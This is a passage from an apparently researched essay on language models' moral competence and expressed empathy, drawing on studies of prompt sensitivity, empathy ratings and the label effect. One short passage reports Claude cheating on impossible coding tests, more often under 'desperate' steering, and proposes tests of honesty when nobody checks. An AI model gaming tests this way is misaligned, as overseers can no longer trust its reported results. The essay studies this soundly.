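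Oh and Demberg gave 50,000 such scenarios to LLaMa2-7B-chat, a small model from Meta, and changed only the presentation. When they relabelled the options "(A)" and "(B)", the model nearly always chose (B) or failed to give a valid answer, which reversed almost all of its apparent preferences. When they swapped the labels so that "Case 2" came first, the model strongly favoured the option labelled "Case 1".

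Indifference might explain part of this. Someone who thinks neither option is better still has to pick one, and choosing the second is as good a method as any. The model sometimes replied that it could not choose because people would die either way, which Oh and Demberg consider a good response in principle. But indifference is hard to justify in the scenarios where the choice is between humans and pets.

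LLaMa2-7B-chat dates from 2023, and much larger models have since replaced it. Oh and Demberg report that small changes to the prompt could easily change the preferences of every model they tested, but those were also early models. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review by the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab at the Australian National University, describes a 2024 study of 20 models on dilemmas between two defensible options. The most advanced models gave the same answer to different wordings of a dilemma only 60% to 80% of the time. According to May, researchers have also found models giving opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether the format was multiple choice or a brief open reply. Models newer than the ones in these studies may be more consistent.

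Models were more reliable when values did not conflict. Oh and Demberg found high accuracy in scenarios that posed no dilemma, and accuracy remained high when they varied the prompt. This reliability helps with a question such as whether the daughter may forge her father's signature on a consent form. But her actual question involves a conflict between her duty to care for him and his right to decide, and the models' answers varied on conflicts of this kind.

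Human advisers are inconsistent too. The lab's review describes a study that compared the abstract values that people and models stated in a questionnaire with their judgements about concrete cases. People's stated values accounted for only 17% to 38% of the variation in their judgements, so a human adviser might praise patient autonomy in general and then tell the daughter to overrule her father. The connection was even weaker in two older models, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, whose stated values accounted for between 1% and 10% of the variation.

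Models can also disagree with each other even when each is fairly consistent in its own judgments. In a study of more than 10,000 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, Llama 2 blamed the person asking in 79% of cases, while Claude Haiku cleared them in 87%. The models shared their errors on everyday etiquette, but on these conflicts, whether a person was blamed or reassured could depend on which model they asked.

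### Noticing what matters

A good adviser to the daughter would first have to notice that she has never said what her father wants. Most tests of moral judgement skip this step. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated models' ethical competence. Almost all presented scenarios with the morally relevant facts already picked out. The survey found only one paper that required models to extract those facts from raw information, and only three that tested whether a model could recognise that it needed more information before judging.

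In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov and colleagues tested the moral competence of language models. They divided it into five abilities: finding the relevant features of a situation, weighing them, connecting them to moral reasons, reaching a coherent judgement, and recognising when information is missing. In their first experiment, which used standard ethical stories, the models generally did better than people without expert training, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four of the five abilities.

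In a second experiment, the researchers wrote new stories that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones and avoided morally loaded words. Several models now did significantly worse than people, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ability to identify what mattered dropped sharply. The standard stories had apparently made the relevant facts easier to identify. A user's own account of a problem is usually more like the new stories, and may leave out the most important fact.

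*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) is more optimistic, finding that models have substantial moral knowledge and that even some smaller ones reason well about moral questions when researchers use better methods to elicit the reasoning. Developers can build better prompting into a product. The finding helps the daughter less if she has to know how to ask, because knowing which considerations to raise is already part of solving the problem.

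Understanding a norm also differs from acting on it. Snoswell and colleagues say that models understand morality far better than they practise it, and that a model's grasp of a moral concept doesn't predict whether it will act on it. The doctor at the private clinic could also understand norms without following them.

To find out whether a model has internalised a norm, researchers would need to give it an incentive to break the norm. They could have the model advise patients on the clinic's behalf, with instructions to keep them in treatment, and have the daughter ask whether a third round is worthwhile. They could then vary the pressure from the clinic, the wording of the question and whether anyone seemed likely to check the answer. Honest advice under all these conditions would be good evidence that the norm governed the model's recommendations, especially if doctors in the same position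 did no better. The same approach could test how a model responds to a user who wants approval for behaving badly, or to a government that asks for advice in a simulated nuclear crisis.

The experiment in which Claude cheated on impossible coding tests partly tests whether it has internalised a norm against cheating, because breaking the rules there brought success. Claude cheated far more often when Sofroniew and colleagues steered it with the "desperate" vector. It does not seem to have firmly internalised a norm that it breaks so readily. But steering directly alters a model's internal workings, and desperation makes people cheat too.

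### If people complete patterns too

In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and Diaz (2026) propose that people, like language models, act by completing patterns. They reject the contrast critics often draw between a model that only continues learned patterns and a person who follows norms. On their account, someone at a hospital bedside in effect asks, "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" and answers from patterns learned over a lifetime, usually without calculating costs and benefits.

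The theory distinguishes explicit norms from implicit ones. A hospital notice asking visitors to leave by eight states an explicit norm, which a newcomer can follow at once. Leibo and colleagues compare this to the way a language model adapts to the text it is given. Implicit norms, such as lowering one's voice on a ward, are part of long-term memory. The nearest equivalent in a model is what training has stored in its weights.

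This account explains why people follow many norms automatically, why the content of a norm can be arbitrary, and why the same person follows different norms in different settings. These facts are harder to explain with theories in which people weigh up rewards. The account also fits the conformity without incentive or commitment that Bicchieri describes. However, the theory starts by modelling people on language models, so its success would not be independent evidence that the two are alike. A theory built on habit or imitation might explain the same facts.

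If Leibo and colleagues are right, a model can't be disqualified as an adviser just because it works by pattern completion. The tests of moral competence would still matter, because they concern what an answer depends on. The nurse changed her advice when the father became delirious, and that counts in her favour however her brain produced the change. A person or machine whose choice depends on whether an option is called "(A)" or "Case 1" has responded to the wrong thing.

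Some differences would also remain outside the adviser's head, such as *sanctions*, the ways other people punish someone who breaks a norm. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), an earlier and longer statement of the theory, holds that patterns of sanctioning create norms. A friend who gives the daughter careless advice may lose her trust, and other relatives will hear about it. Models also get something like sanctions during training, when graders mark down bad answers, but the graders are seldom the people who will live with the advice. If the daughter reproaches a model, it may change its answer in that conversation, but this doesn't normally alter the model her neighbour uses the next day.

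Models can take part in sanctioning people. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* had 21 models assign good or bad reputations to people who helped or refused to help someone else. When the person needing help was in good standing, all but one model gave helpers a good reputation and refusers a bad one, which is what the norms that best sustain cooperation require. People also judge models by shared norms. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants rated how appropriate it was for a person, or a model acting for a person, to divide money in various ways with someone who had no say. They considered the same division most appropriate in both cases, but rated the model's conduct as less appropriate overall. Their disapproval could lead a company to change the model or a user to abandon it, but it is unclear whether the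 model would be worse off.

Shame can enforce a norm even when only the person who broke it knows. Models predict reasonably well when people will feel ashamed, but they could do this without having anything like shame themselves. A model would have a functional version of shame if breaking a norm produced an internal state that made it less likely to do so again, even when nobody could find out. Shame doesn't always improve advice, though. A doctor who is ashamed of having missed an early symptom may avoid the subject when the family needs to hear about it.

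The last difference is membership of a community. The daughter's aunt lives under the rules she describes. She may have nursed a parent herself, she will be at the funeral, and she can tell the rest of the family that they have pushed the father hard enough. If they listen, she will have slightly changed what the family expects of its members. A model can describe the family's norms and suggest words for challenging them, but it can't challenge them as a member of the family.

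An outsider also has advantages. The aunt may be unable to imagine that a good daughter would let her father stop treatment, or may keep quiet because the family would hold it against her. A model is outside the family, so the daughter might find it easier to ask it whether the family's expectations are fair to her father. But that would help only if the model did not replace those expectations with its own picture of American norms without telling her.

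## Why are AI replies so often rated more empathic than human ones?

Expressed empathy is easier to study than the other kinds because readers can judge it from words alone. In the usual experiment, researchers collect replies to the same message from a model and from people, hide who wrote which, and ask readers to score them. The models' replies usually score higher, in large part because of who the human writers were and how much time they had.

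### The size of the lead

A 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues made the subject famous. They gave ChatGPT 195 questions from AskDocs, a Reddit forum where doctors answer strangers' medical questions. Clinicians then scored both sets of answers without knowing who had written them. They rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors', and preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of evaluations, according to *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026).

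Later studies mostly agreed. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies that compared models with doctors, nurses and other health workers. Models scored significantly higher in 13 of them, and both exceptions were in dermatology. Thirteen studies, not exactly the same ones, had data that the reviewers could combine. The combined difference was 0.87, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.20. This is a standardised difference, which makes ratings from different scales comparable:

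standardised difference = (average AI rating − average human rating) ÷ standard deviation of the ratings

The standard deviation measures how widely ratings spread around their average. Suppose human replies average 5 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 2. A difference of 0.87 standard deviations would put the average AI reply at about 6.7. If both sets of ratings follow a bell curve with the same spread, the average AI reply is rated higher than about 81% of human replies. Howcroft and colleagues calculate that a randomly chosen AI reply would be rated higher than a randomly chosen human reply about 73% of the time. This figure is lower because AI replies vary too.

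The studies behind this average had very different results. One found that dermatologists led by 0.99, and another that GPT-4 led by 2.08 when answering patients' complaints. Nearly all measured empathy with a question or coding scheme that the researchers devised themselves. The only one to use an established questionnaire had patients compare ChatGPT's and neurologists' answers to questions about multiple sclerosis, and it found the smallest AI lead, 0.15. On the same assumptions, the average AI reply in that study outscored only about 56% of the neurologists' replies. The study covered just four questions, but it is a reason to doubt that the lead is generally as large as 0.87.

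Richter and colleagues combined four studies and found a larger difference of 1.02. At least three of the four were also in the earlier review, so the two results are not independent. Their review adds a study of inflammatory bowel disease in which ChatGPT and specialists scored almost the same, at 3.98 and 3.95 out of 5.

### The text and the name on it

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, separated the effect of the words from the effect of believing that a doctor wrote them. They reused 65 of the AskDocs questions with their original answers. Each of 1,454 participants read one question and one answer, imagined being the patient, and rated the answer's empathy from 1 to 5. The researchers told some participants the truth about the author and misled the others. The average ratings were:

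| Who wrote the answer | Readers told "a doctor" | Readers told "a chatbot" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| A doctor | 2.58 | 2.33 |

ChatGPT's wording raised empathy ratings by about one point, while naming a doctor as the author raised them by about a third of a point. ChatGPT's answers therefore kept most of their lead even when readers knew who had written each answer. Ratings of trust and quality followed the same pattern. The researchers excluded about 40% of recruits, partly for failing to recall the stated author, so the label may matter less to readers who pay little attention to it. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026) found that people often choose human empathy when they have the option, so a high rating for AI replies does not mean people prefer to get empathy from AI.

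AI's lead is limited to some kinds of expressed empathy. In two experiments on relationship advice, Festor and colleagues found that readers rated the model's advice higher than human advice for seeming to understand the advisee and wanting to help. The model had no consistent advantage in seeming to share the advisee's emotions or experiences.

### Length and time

In the study by Ayers and colleagues, ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words, while the doctors' answers averaged 52. A longer answer has more room for kindness, and readers may take its length as a sign of effort. Ruben and colleagues had research assistants code the answers for 13 features without knowing who wrote them. The answers differed most in how hurried the writer seemed, with averages of 2.42 for doctors and 1.11 for ChatGPT on a scale from 1 to 3.

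Some comparisons barely separate empathy from length. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication* (2026), Schulz, Adämmer and colleagues showed 224 people a physiotherapist's answer of about 55 words, followed by a ChatGPT answer of about 290 words with headings and detailed exercises. About 86% gave ChatGPT the higher overall score for empathy, and almost the same share thought its length more appropriate. Readers may have preferred the fuller answer and so rated it higher on everything. Howcroft and colleagues reviewed a study of questions about breast reconstruction in which ChatGPT's lead over clinicians was no longer statistically significant when its answers were brief.

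Length doesn't fully explain the higher ratings. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) paid 27 people with degrees in psychology or related fields to answer Reddit posts about personal troubles as a close friend would, and as empathically as they could. Their replies averaged 234 words, as long as GPT-4 Turbo's and longer than those of the other two models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Readers still rated the human replies 3.71 out of 5 and the models' replies between 4.14 and 4.20.

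That is a standardised difference of about 0.4, less than half the figure for health workers. The two kinds of study differ in many ways, and a few of the paid writers may have used AI, which would have narrowed the gap. Even so, the contrast suggests that a good part of AI's lead over doctors arises because the doctors are short of time and the AI is not.

### A template that readers like

To see what else the models were doing, Gueorguieva and colleagues split each reply into moves of ten kinds, such as paraphrasing what someone has said, validating a feeling or giving advice. They then wrote each reply as a string of letters, one per move, and looked for the pattern that fitted the most strings.

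In the pattern they found, a reply may open with sympathy, then paraphrases and validates in any order, and then gives advice and information. After that, it alternates between comfort and more advice. A model following this pattern might tell the daughter that it is sorry to hear about her father, that she is dealing with a lot and that anyone would feel torn. It would then suggest talking to the oncologist, remind her that she is doing her best and recommend a support group.

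This template fitted 83% to 90% of replies from the three models it was developed on, and 60% to 83% of those from three newer models. It fitted 40% of replies by people with psychology degrees and 6% of popular Reddit comments on similar posts.

The researchers suggest that the template explains the high ratings, but they did not test whether replies that follow it score higher. The study by Ruben and colleagues provides some support. ChatGPT's answers contained more validation, reassurance and signs of listening than the doctors' did. Among the doctors' answers, those with more of this language received higher empathy ratings. The coded features explained 62% of the variation in ratings of the doctors' answers but only 22% for ChatGPT's, perhaps because nearly all of ChatGPT's answers had them.

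A reply can be rated highly for its supportive phrases even if it shows little insight into the person. In one AskDocs question, a 28-year-old whose cardiologist was checking for a narrowed aorta was terrified after reading that people who go untreated in infancy live to 35 on average. The doctor explained that the figure describes people who never get treatment and that the patient would not suddenly drop dead. ChatGPT acknowledged the anxiety several times, described the condition and suggested seeing a mental health professional, but never mentioned the figure that had caused the fear. The doctor's answer shows more cognitive empathy, although ChatGPT's has more of the phrases that readers associate with empathy.

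The template also has few questions and no personal stories. In the first part of the study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, the three models asked a question in about 1% to 11% of their replies. They never described a similar experience of their own, which 17% of the paid writers and 68% of the Reddit commenters did. The absence of such stories may be why models have no clear advantage in seeming to share someone's emotions. The lack of questions matters more to the daughter, because an adviser who asks nothing will not find out what her father wants. However, the researchers had asked for a single reply of 100 to 150 words, and a model might ask more in a longer conversation.

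The effect could also weaken with repetition. Each reader in that study scored four to eight replies, and Gueorguieva and colleagues expect people to notice the formula only after several conversations. Someone who consults a model every evening may be less impressed by its sympathy than these readers were.

### The best of many writers

In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026), the psychologist Mark Thornton argues that the models' success resembles the "wisdom of the crowd", in which the average of many guesses is more accurate than most of the individual guesses. At a livestock fair in 1906, for example, visitors' estimates of an animal's weight varied widely, but their average was remarkably close. A model learns from a vast number of people comforting one another. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* (2026), Thornton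 says that combining many replies "wears off the sharp edges" of individual ones. On this view, AI replies often get higher ratings because readers are comparing one person with a blend of many people.

The averaging account explains why model replies are so alike and so rarely clumsy. But it can't be complete, because a model that reproduced the average forum comment would often talk about itself, as most of the Reddit commenters did. The models' choice of moves was much closer to that of the writers with psychology degrees. Training on graders' preferences probably helps produce this more professional manner. Averaging the guesses worked at the fair because the animal had a true weight, but no single reply is right for every grieving person, and averaging may remove the blunt or unusual remark that a particular person needed to hear.

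### Feeling it without showing it

People also score poorly because they don't put the empathy they feel into words. That would explain why *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* found almost no link between felt and written empathy. Participants comforted a model playing someone with a trouble such as a lost job or a parent's cancer. In 87% of reports afterwards, participants said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but when a model scored the conversations, only 9% showed it effectively. About 22% of the messages gave unrequested advice, dismissed the other person's feelings or turned the conversation to the writer, though many of these probably came from a sincere wish to help.

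Human replies are rated lower partly because people lack skill, but they can improve quickly. Some participants received written feedback from an AI coach between conversations. Their overall scores rose by 0.98 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for people who watched two short instructional videos and 1.26 for people who had both. The coached participants did not write longer messages or start to write like a model, and the template that Gueorguieva and colleagues had found was no more common after coaching by the AI alone.

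The coach and the scoring model used the same account of good empathic communication, so the coach was in effect training participants to score well. Ratings from a separate group of human readers give some reassurance. These readers could not distinguish conversations that were one point apart, but they preferred the higher-scoring one 93% of the time when the gap was ten points. However, nobody in the experiment was really suffering, and participants might have tried harder for a friend.

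The coach's rules do not fully explain the models' success either. Unrequested advice is a mistake under those rules, but the models that readers liked so much in the first part of the template study gave advice in about 90% or more of their replies. Readers seem to have forgiven the advice when sympathy came first. An adviser who follows the rules strictly might sound more empathic to a counsellor but less useful to the daughter, who asked what to do.

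### Closer to a real consultation

The AskDocs doctors were answering strangers for free, and Ruben and colleagues warn that they probably write differently to their own patients. Only two of the 15 studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed had clinicians reply to their own patients with access to their records. One favoured GPT-4 and the other favoured the dermatologists. Two studies can't settle the matter, but they suggest that models may have a smaller advantage, or none, over doctors who know the patient.

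In all 15 studies, the people who scored empathy were observers, not the patients who had asked for help. An observer may admire a well-written condolence that would irritate someone in the middle of a crisis. Some evidence does come from people who received the replies themselves. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), which concerned verbal harassment, participants felt more heard after a model's reply (an average of 5.43) than after one from a human expert (4.15) or a non-expert (4.39). They also felt better able to cope, though feeling this just after reading a message doesn't show that they coped better a month later.

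Most experiments also stop after one reply. The study of inflammatory bowel disease included some excerpts from longer consultations, and in those, readers found ChatGPT less empathetic than the doctors. The study suggests that ChatGPT may have missed emotional cues that built up over several turns. Written tests exclude much of what people do in person. A nurse can sit beside the daughter, wait while she cries and notice that she looks away when someone mentions her father's wishes.

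A smaller problem is that Howcroft and colleagues mostly had results from older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (2026) compared GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with doctors' replies on Reddit, and assessors again judged the doctors' replies worse on empathy and on nearly everything else.

AI's lead in empathy ratings may be smaller where the stakes are highest. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (2026), thirty health professionals rated explanations about end-of-life care in intensive care. They scored a model's explanations and doctors' explanations about equally for empathy, with an estimated 42% and 43% of ratings reaching at least 4. When doctors revised the model's drafts, the figure was 85%. A doctor who knows the patient could add details that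 weren't available to the model. However, the professionals' ratings don't show how a family would react.

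## Is care that nobody feels worth less to the person who receives it?

Suppose the daughter gets the same message twice one evening, once from a model and once from her aunt, saying that anyone in her place would be frightened and that being frightened doesn't make her a bad daughter. People rating the messages blind could not tell them apart, since the words are identical, but many people would say the aunt's is worth more. They could mean any of three things. The *value claim* is that care somebody feels is better for the person who receives it. The *preference claim* is that people want such care more. The *advice claim* is that advice is worse when nobody feels any care. Each could be true without the others. For example, the daughter may prefer her aunt's advice even when the model's is better.

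### What the giver spends

In *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023), the psychologist Anat Perry notes that people respond well to a model's empathy until they learn that it came from AI. She offers two explanations. The first is that they no longer feel that someone is sharing their pain or joy. The second is that human empathy involves giving something up. People have limited time and emotional energy and can't empathise with everyone, so someone who listens to the daughter for an hour has chosen her over other uses of that hour. A model gives up nothing comparable, so its attention doesn't show that she is important to anyone.

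In a later talk, *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (2026), Perry describes empathy as a costly signal, which people trust because it is hard to fake. It helps them predict how the giver will behave later. An aunt who stays on the phone until midnight will probably also drive to the hospital on Thursday, whereas a message from a model is evidence only that the model will send more. If this is right, the daughter has a practical reason to value her aunt's message more, because it helps her judge whom she can count on. The account does less to explain why people value sympathy from a stranger on a train, who will never do anything else for them.

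The philosophers Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, reply that the value of empathy doesn't depend only on what the recipient thinks of it. A parent's empathy is good for a child who doubts it, and therapy can help people who distrust psychologists. People's dismissal of AI empathy therefore doesn't show that it is worthless. This is a fair answer to an argument from people's reactions, but by the same reasoning, a user's delight in a model's sympathy doesn't show that the sympathy is valuable. Tagesson and Stenseke also expect attitudes to change, and cite an experiment in which people found an AI more empathetic after the researchers led them to believe that it had caring motives, but changing what users believe about a model would not make it care.

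On scarcity, they cite a study in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and more willing to hug someone from another group. The people they hugged would hardly value the hug less if they knew the giver believed this, so empathy can be valuable even when the giver doesn't think of it as scarce. However, part of Perry's argument still stands, because the giver spent a moment on one person and not on another.

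Tagesson and Stenseke also imagine a personalised model that cares about its own user more than anyone else. That would answer the complaint that a model is equally kind to everybody. It is less clear that the model would have chosen its user, since a company would have set the preference and could sell the same thing to someone else. But choice may matter less than the argument from sacrifice suggests, since few people think parents' love is worth less because they rarely choose which child to love.

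### Contact with someone who cares

Another argument for the value claim doesn't depend on effort. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experiences they liked. A person in the machine would believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend when neither was happening. Nozick thought that most people would refuse to plug in for life, and concluded that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. *Does it matter if empathic AI has no empathy?* (Shteynberg, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) uses the machine to argue that contact with a mind that really cares matters in itself. Someone who feels cared for when nobody cares doesn't have that contact.

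How much this proves depends on what makes a life go well. If only experiences count, the model's message is worth as much as the aunt's whenever it comforts the daughter equally. If getting what you want is what counts, the message's worth depends on whether she wants somebody to care or only wants to calm down and sleep. A third view is that being loved is good for people whether or not they notice it. On that view, the model's message lacks something even for a user who is content.

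People also have reasons to refuse Nozick's machine that have nothing to do with care. If they plugged in, they would give up their lives, including their children, while a conversation with a model takes an evening. The daughter also knows that she is talking to a model, whereas the person in the tank is mistaken about nearly everything.

A closer comparison is a case where she discovers that a program wrote her aunt's messages for a year. She would feel cheated, partly because her aunt had lied. But even if nobody had lied, she would have reason to regret that her aunt had not been thinking of her all year. That intuition supports the value claim, but it doesn't imply that the program's messages were worthless or that they harmed her.

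Misselhorn, who denies that machines can empathise, adds an argument from respect in an essay that Stuff (2024) also published. She asks whether it is enough for a lonely, old or mentally disturbed person to project emotions onto a device that has none. She thinks respect requires somebody who acknowledges that person's needs and suffering. Her argument is most convincing against a care home that replaces its staff with chatbots, because the residents could reasonably conclude that nobody thought they were worth spending an hour with. It is much weaker when the daughter herself opens an app at three in the morning, because letting her do so does not deny her recognition.

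### Does simulated care deceive?

Critics also accuse simulated care of being dishonest. In *That Breaks My Heart*, Oliver (2026) held twelve conversations with each of four chatbots (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Claude) to examine how they respond empathetically, and how they may do so as if they had emotions of their own. The title is an example of such a response. Taken literally, it is a statement about the speaker, and nobody has good evidence that it is true of a model. Perry told Nautilus that a chatbot that says it feels your pain is "just faking it".

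Even defenders of AI empathy object when a company hides that a machine is replying. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, in *In praise of empathic AI* (2024), call this "dishonest and manipulative" and say users deserve to know that the source, by most intuitions, has no real emotions.

Users who are told that they are talking to a machine may still believe that it cares about them. Over a third of users in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey held that belief. A company that encourages it without evidence could mislead its users even if it tells them that they are talking to a machine.

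Other users know that they are talking to a machine, doubt that it feels anything and still find it comforting. Inzlicht and colleagues compare them to television viewers who become absorbed in a fictional character's life. The researchers also noticed that ChatGPT used the language of shared feeling while stating that it could not share feelings the way humans do. Users who believe that disclaimer have not been deceived in any ordinary sense.

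A weaker version of the charge applies even to them. People who cry at a film don't usually rely on its characters for medical advice. If "I'm worried about you" makes the daughter more willing to follow a recommendation, it influences her by expressing a concern that may not exist. A developer could avoid most of this by having the model talk about her situation rather than its own feelings. "That sounds frightening" may comfort her about as well without making any claim about what the model feels.

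### What the recipient gets

Inzlicht and colleagues ask what a model's expressions of empathy do for people, leaving aside whether the model can have empathy. They point out that human empathy has well-known faults. People tire of it, avoid giving it to strangers, favour members of their own group and bend the rules for someone they feel sorry for. ChatGPT showed none of these faults when they tried prompts based on classic experiments. These were informal tests of an early system's written responses, so they are weak evidence about current models. Another advantage they mention has firmer support. People often disclose more to a virtual agent because they worry less about being judged.

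In *AI Alarmism Trades on Fear, Not Facts*, Inzlicht and Cameron, two members of the group, complain that critics compare AI with an ideal of human care, when real friends, relatives and therapists are sometimes distracted and only going through the motions. Nautilus' *What's wrong with having an AI friend* quotes Paul Bloom, another member, as saying that for most people, "real human attention is scarce". The daughter's aunt, for example, may be asleep or tired of the subject.

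This is a good argument for using a model when nobody else is available, but it doesn't refute the claim that care nobody feels is worth less. Such care could be worth less and still be better than none. Inzlicht and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They leave open whether people feel most cared for when someone has willingly made the effort, and they list several ways AI empathy could do harm. People who get used to tireless sympathy may find their friends' sympathy disappointing. They may also leave comforting others to AI and lose the ability to do it themselves. And a model that sympathises unconditionally may encourage someone who wants to exploit a partner or a parent.

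### When people choose for themselves

Most experiments assign people to receive a reply from a human or a machine, but in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose. In the first study, each participant imagined 20 distressing events, such as arriving at their parents' house and finding that their father had died in his sleep. After each one, they picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI" and read a reply that really came from that source. Research assistants had written the human replies, and GPT-4o had written the AI replies. The second study repeated this with students. The third used both good and bad events and better human replies, some written by trained crisis responders.

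In the fourth study, participants described six experiences of their own and chose who should respond to each. The researchers then obtained replies to up to two of these experiences, one from GPT-4o and one from an online stranger, matching the participant's choices. The last column of the table gives AI's lead in points on a seven-point scale, for overall quality in the first study and for empathy in the others.

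| Study | Participants | Chose the human | Participants who mostly chose AI | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Imagined suffering | 152 online | 57.1% | 25% | 0.89 |
| 2. Imagined suffering | 196 students | 57.8% | 16% | 0.83 |
| 3. Imagined good and bad events, better human replies | 195 students | 62.1% | 11% | 0.18 |
| 4. Their own experiences | 148 online | 58.4% | 26% | 0.26 |

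These results support the preference claim, but the preference was mild. In the first study, participants chose the human about eleven times out of twenty, and some may have alternated between the decks out of curiosity. People also rated only replies from the source they had picked, so they may have chosen AI for the troubles they expected it to handle well. AI's higher ratings are still notable because everybody knew which replies it had written. Its replies also made people feel more heard in each of the three studies that measured this separately.

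The researchers used the same studies to test Perry's argument about effort, and the results partly supported it. Participants who thought a reply had taken more effort also found it more empathetic, and the link was stronger for human replies. In the second study, each extra point of perceived effort went with 1.00 extra points of perceived empathy for human replies and 0.59 for AI replies. But in all four studies, participants thought the AI had made more effort than the humans. Wenger and colleagues suggest that people may have answered as if the AI were a person, or may not have considered that an AI can easily write a kind paragraph. So people value effort, as Perry says, but they judge it from the text, often wrongly.

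The human writers were all strangers. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Cameron says he might accept a less skilful response from someone he knows well, such as his best friend. The daughter faces that choice between her aunt and a model, but the experiments did not test it.

Other evidence suggests that some people strongly prefer a human. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) offered participants an immediate AI response or a delayed human one. According to Nautilus, 40% were willing to wait up to two years for the human, while the other 60% preferred to hear from the chatbot at once. Those who chose a human hoped for someone who could truly understand them, share their emotions and care. A two-year wait is easy to accept when little depends on the answer, so the figure is probably better evidence of what people value than of what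 they would do in a crisis.

The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that some participants chose to wait just so that a human would read what they had written. They would get no reply, so better wording can't explain their choice. It is the clearest sign in these experiments that some people want contact with another mind for its own sake, as the argument from Nozick's machine would lead us to expect.

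### The same words under another name

The label effect is the change in how people rate the same words when a different author is named, as happened with the AskDocs answers. In the first study by Rubin and colleagues, participants described a recent emotional experience, then waited 60 seconds for a reply they believed was being written by either an AI or another participant. An AI wrote every reply. People who thought theirs came from a human rated it as more empathic, by 0.34 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average reply labeled human scored higher than about 63% of those labeled AI.

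Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the experiment with 272 people and a different model and found a difference of 0.47. Across the nine original studies, with 6,282 participants, replies labeled as human also produced more positive emotions and fewer negative ones.

Rubin and colleagues found that the label made almost no difference when they had the model show mainly that it understood the person, but it mattered when the reply expressed shared feeling or concern. This fits Perry's explanation well, since people seem willing to believe that a machine has understood them but not that it feels for them.

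People also gave lower ratings to supposedly human replies if they suspected that AI had helped, though Zhao did not find this reliably in the smaller sample. In BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, Perry warns that people who run their messages through AI risk making their words feel hollow, but Cameron suggests that someone too tired to write another condolence message might use AI as a guide. If the daughter's aunt did this, her letter could be better written but mean less to her niece.

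Part of the label effect may be a general distrust of AI. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) found that an AI label lowered ratings of empathy by 0.27 standard deviations and ratings of reliability by 0.28. A label naming both a human and AI had about the same effect. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy until people learn a machine wrote the text* describes a study of therapy transcripts. Readers who learned the true sources rated the human transcripts higher for empathy and also for factual correctness, which AI's lack of feelings can't explain.

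The label also doesn't always outweigh the words. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) gave people who had described a difficult situation a response written by either an AI or a human, and varied which source they named. People felt more heard when an AI had written the response, but less heard when they were told it came from an AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports that with accurate labels, the two effects roughly cancelled out and people felt equally heard by both.

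Festor and colleagues found that labeling relationship advice as AI-written had no reliable effect on how 641 readers rated it. In a second experiment with more prominent labels, 500 readers rated advice labeled as AI-written 0.26 standard deviations lower for overall quality and 0.21 lower for shared emotion, but they rated advice that AI had actually written 0.53 higher for quality. These readers were judging advice meant for somebody else, which may be why they cared less about who had written it.

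People sometimes prefer support that has no person behind it. In the first experiment in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026), 600 people imagined that a supervisor had been rude to them and then heard the same supportive recording, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI. Those who thought it came from an AI were 0.44 standard deviations less afraid of being judged and 0.57 standard deviations less anxious. In a later experiment, people had real exchanges with either a person or a chatbot. Those who talked to the chatbot again feared judgement less, but overall they felt no better than those who talked to a person.

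These experiments concerned minor slights, but the same fear could affect the daughter. If part of her wants the treatment to end because she is exhausted, she may find it easier to admit this to something she thinks can't be shocked. A listener who cares about her may also have opinions about her, and it's hard to get that care without this risk.

### What a label cannot change

The label experiments show that people benefit from *believing* that somebody cares. In the first study by Rubin and colleagues, no human had written to anyone, so neither group received any human care. The value claim is about what real care adds when the experience is otherwise the same, and comparing experiences cannot measure that. Such experiments provide only indirect evidence about the claim, by showing what comforts people and what they want. This evidence matters a good deal if well-being consists in comfort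 or in getting what one wants, but less if being cared for is good in itself.

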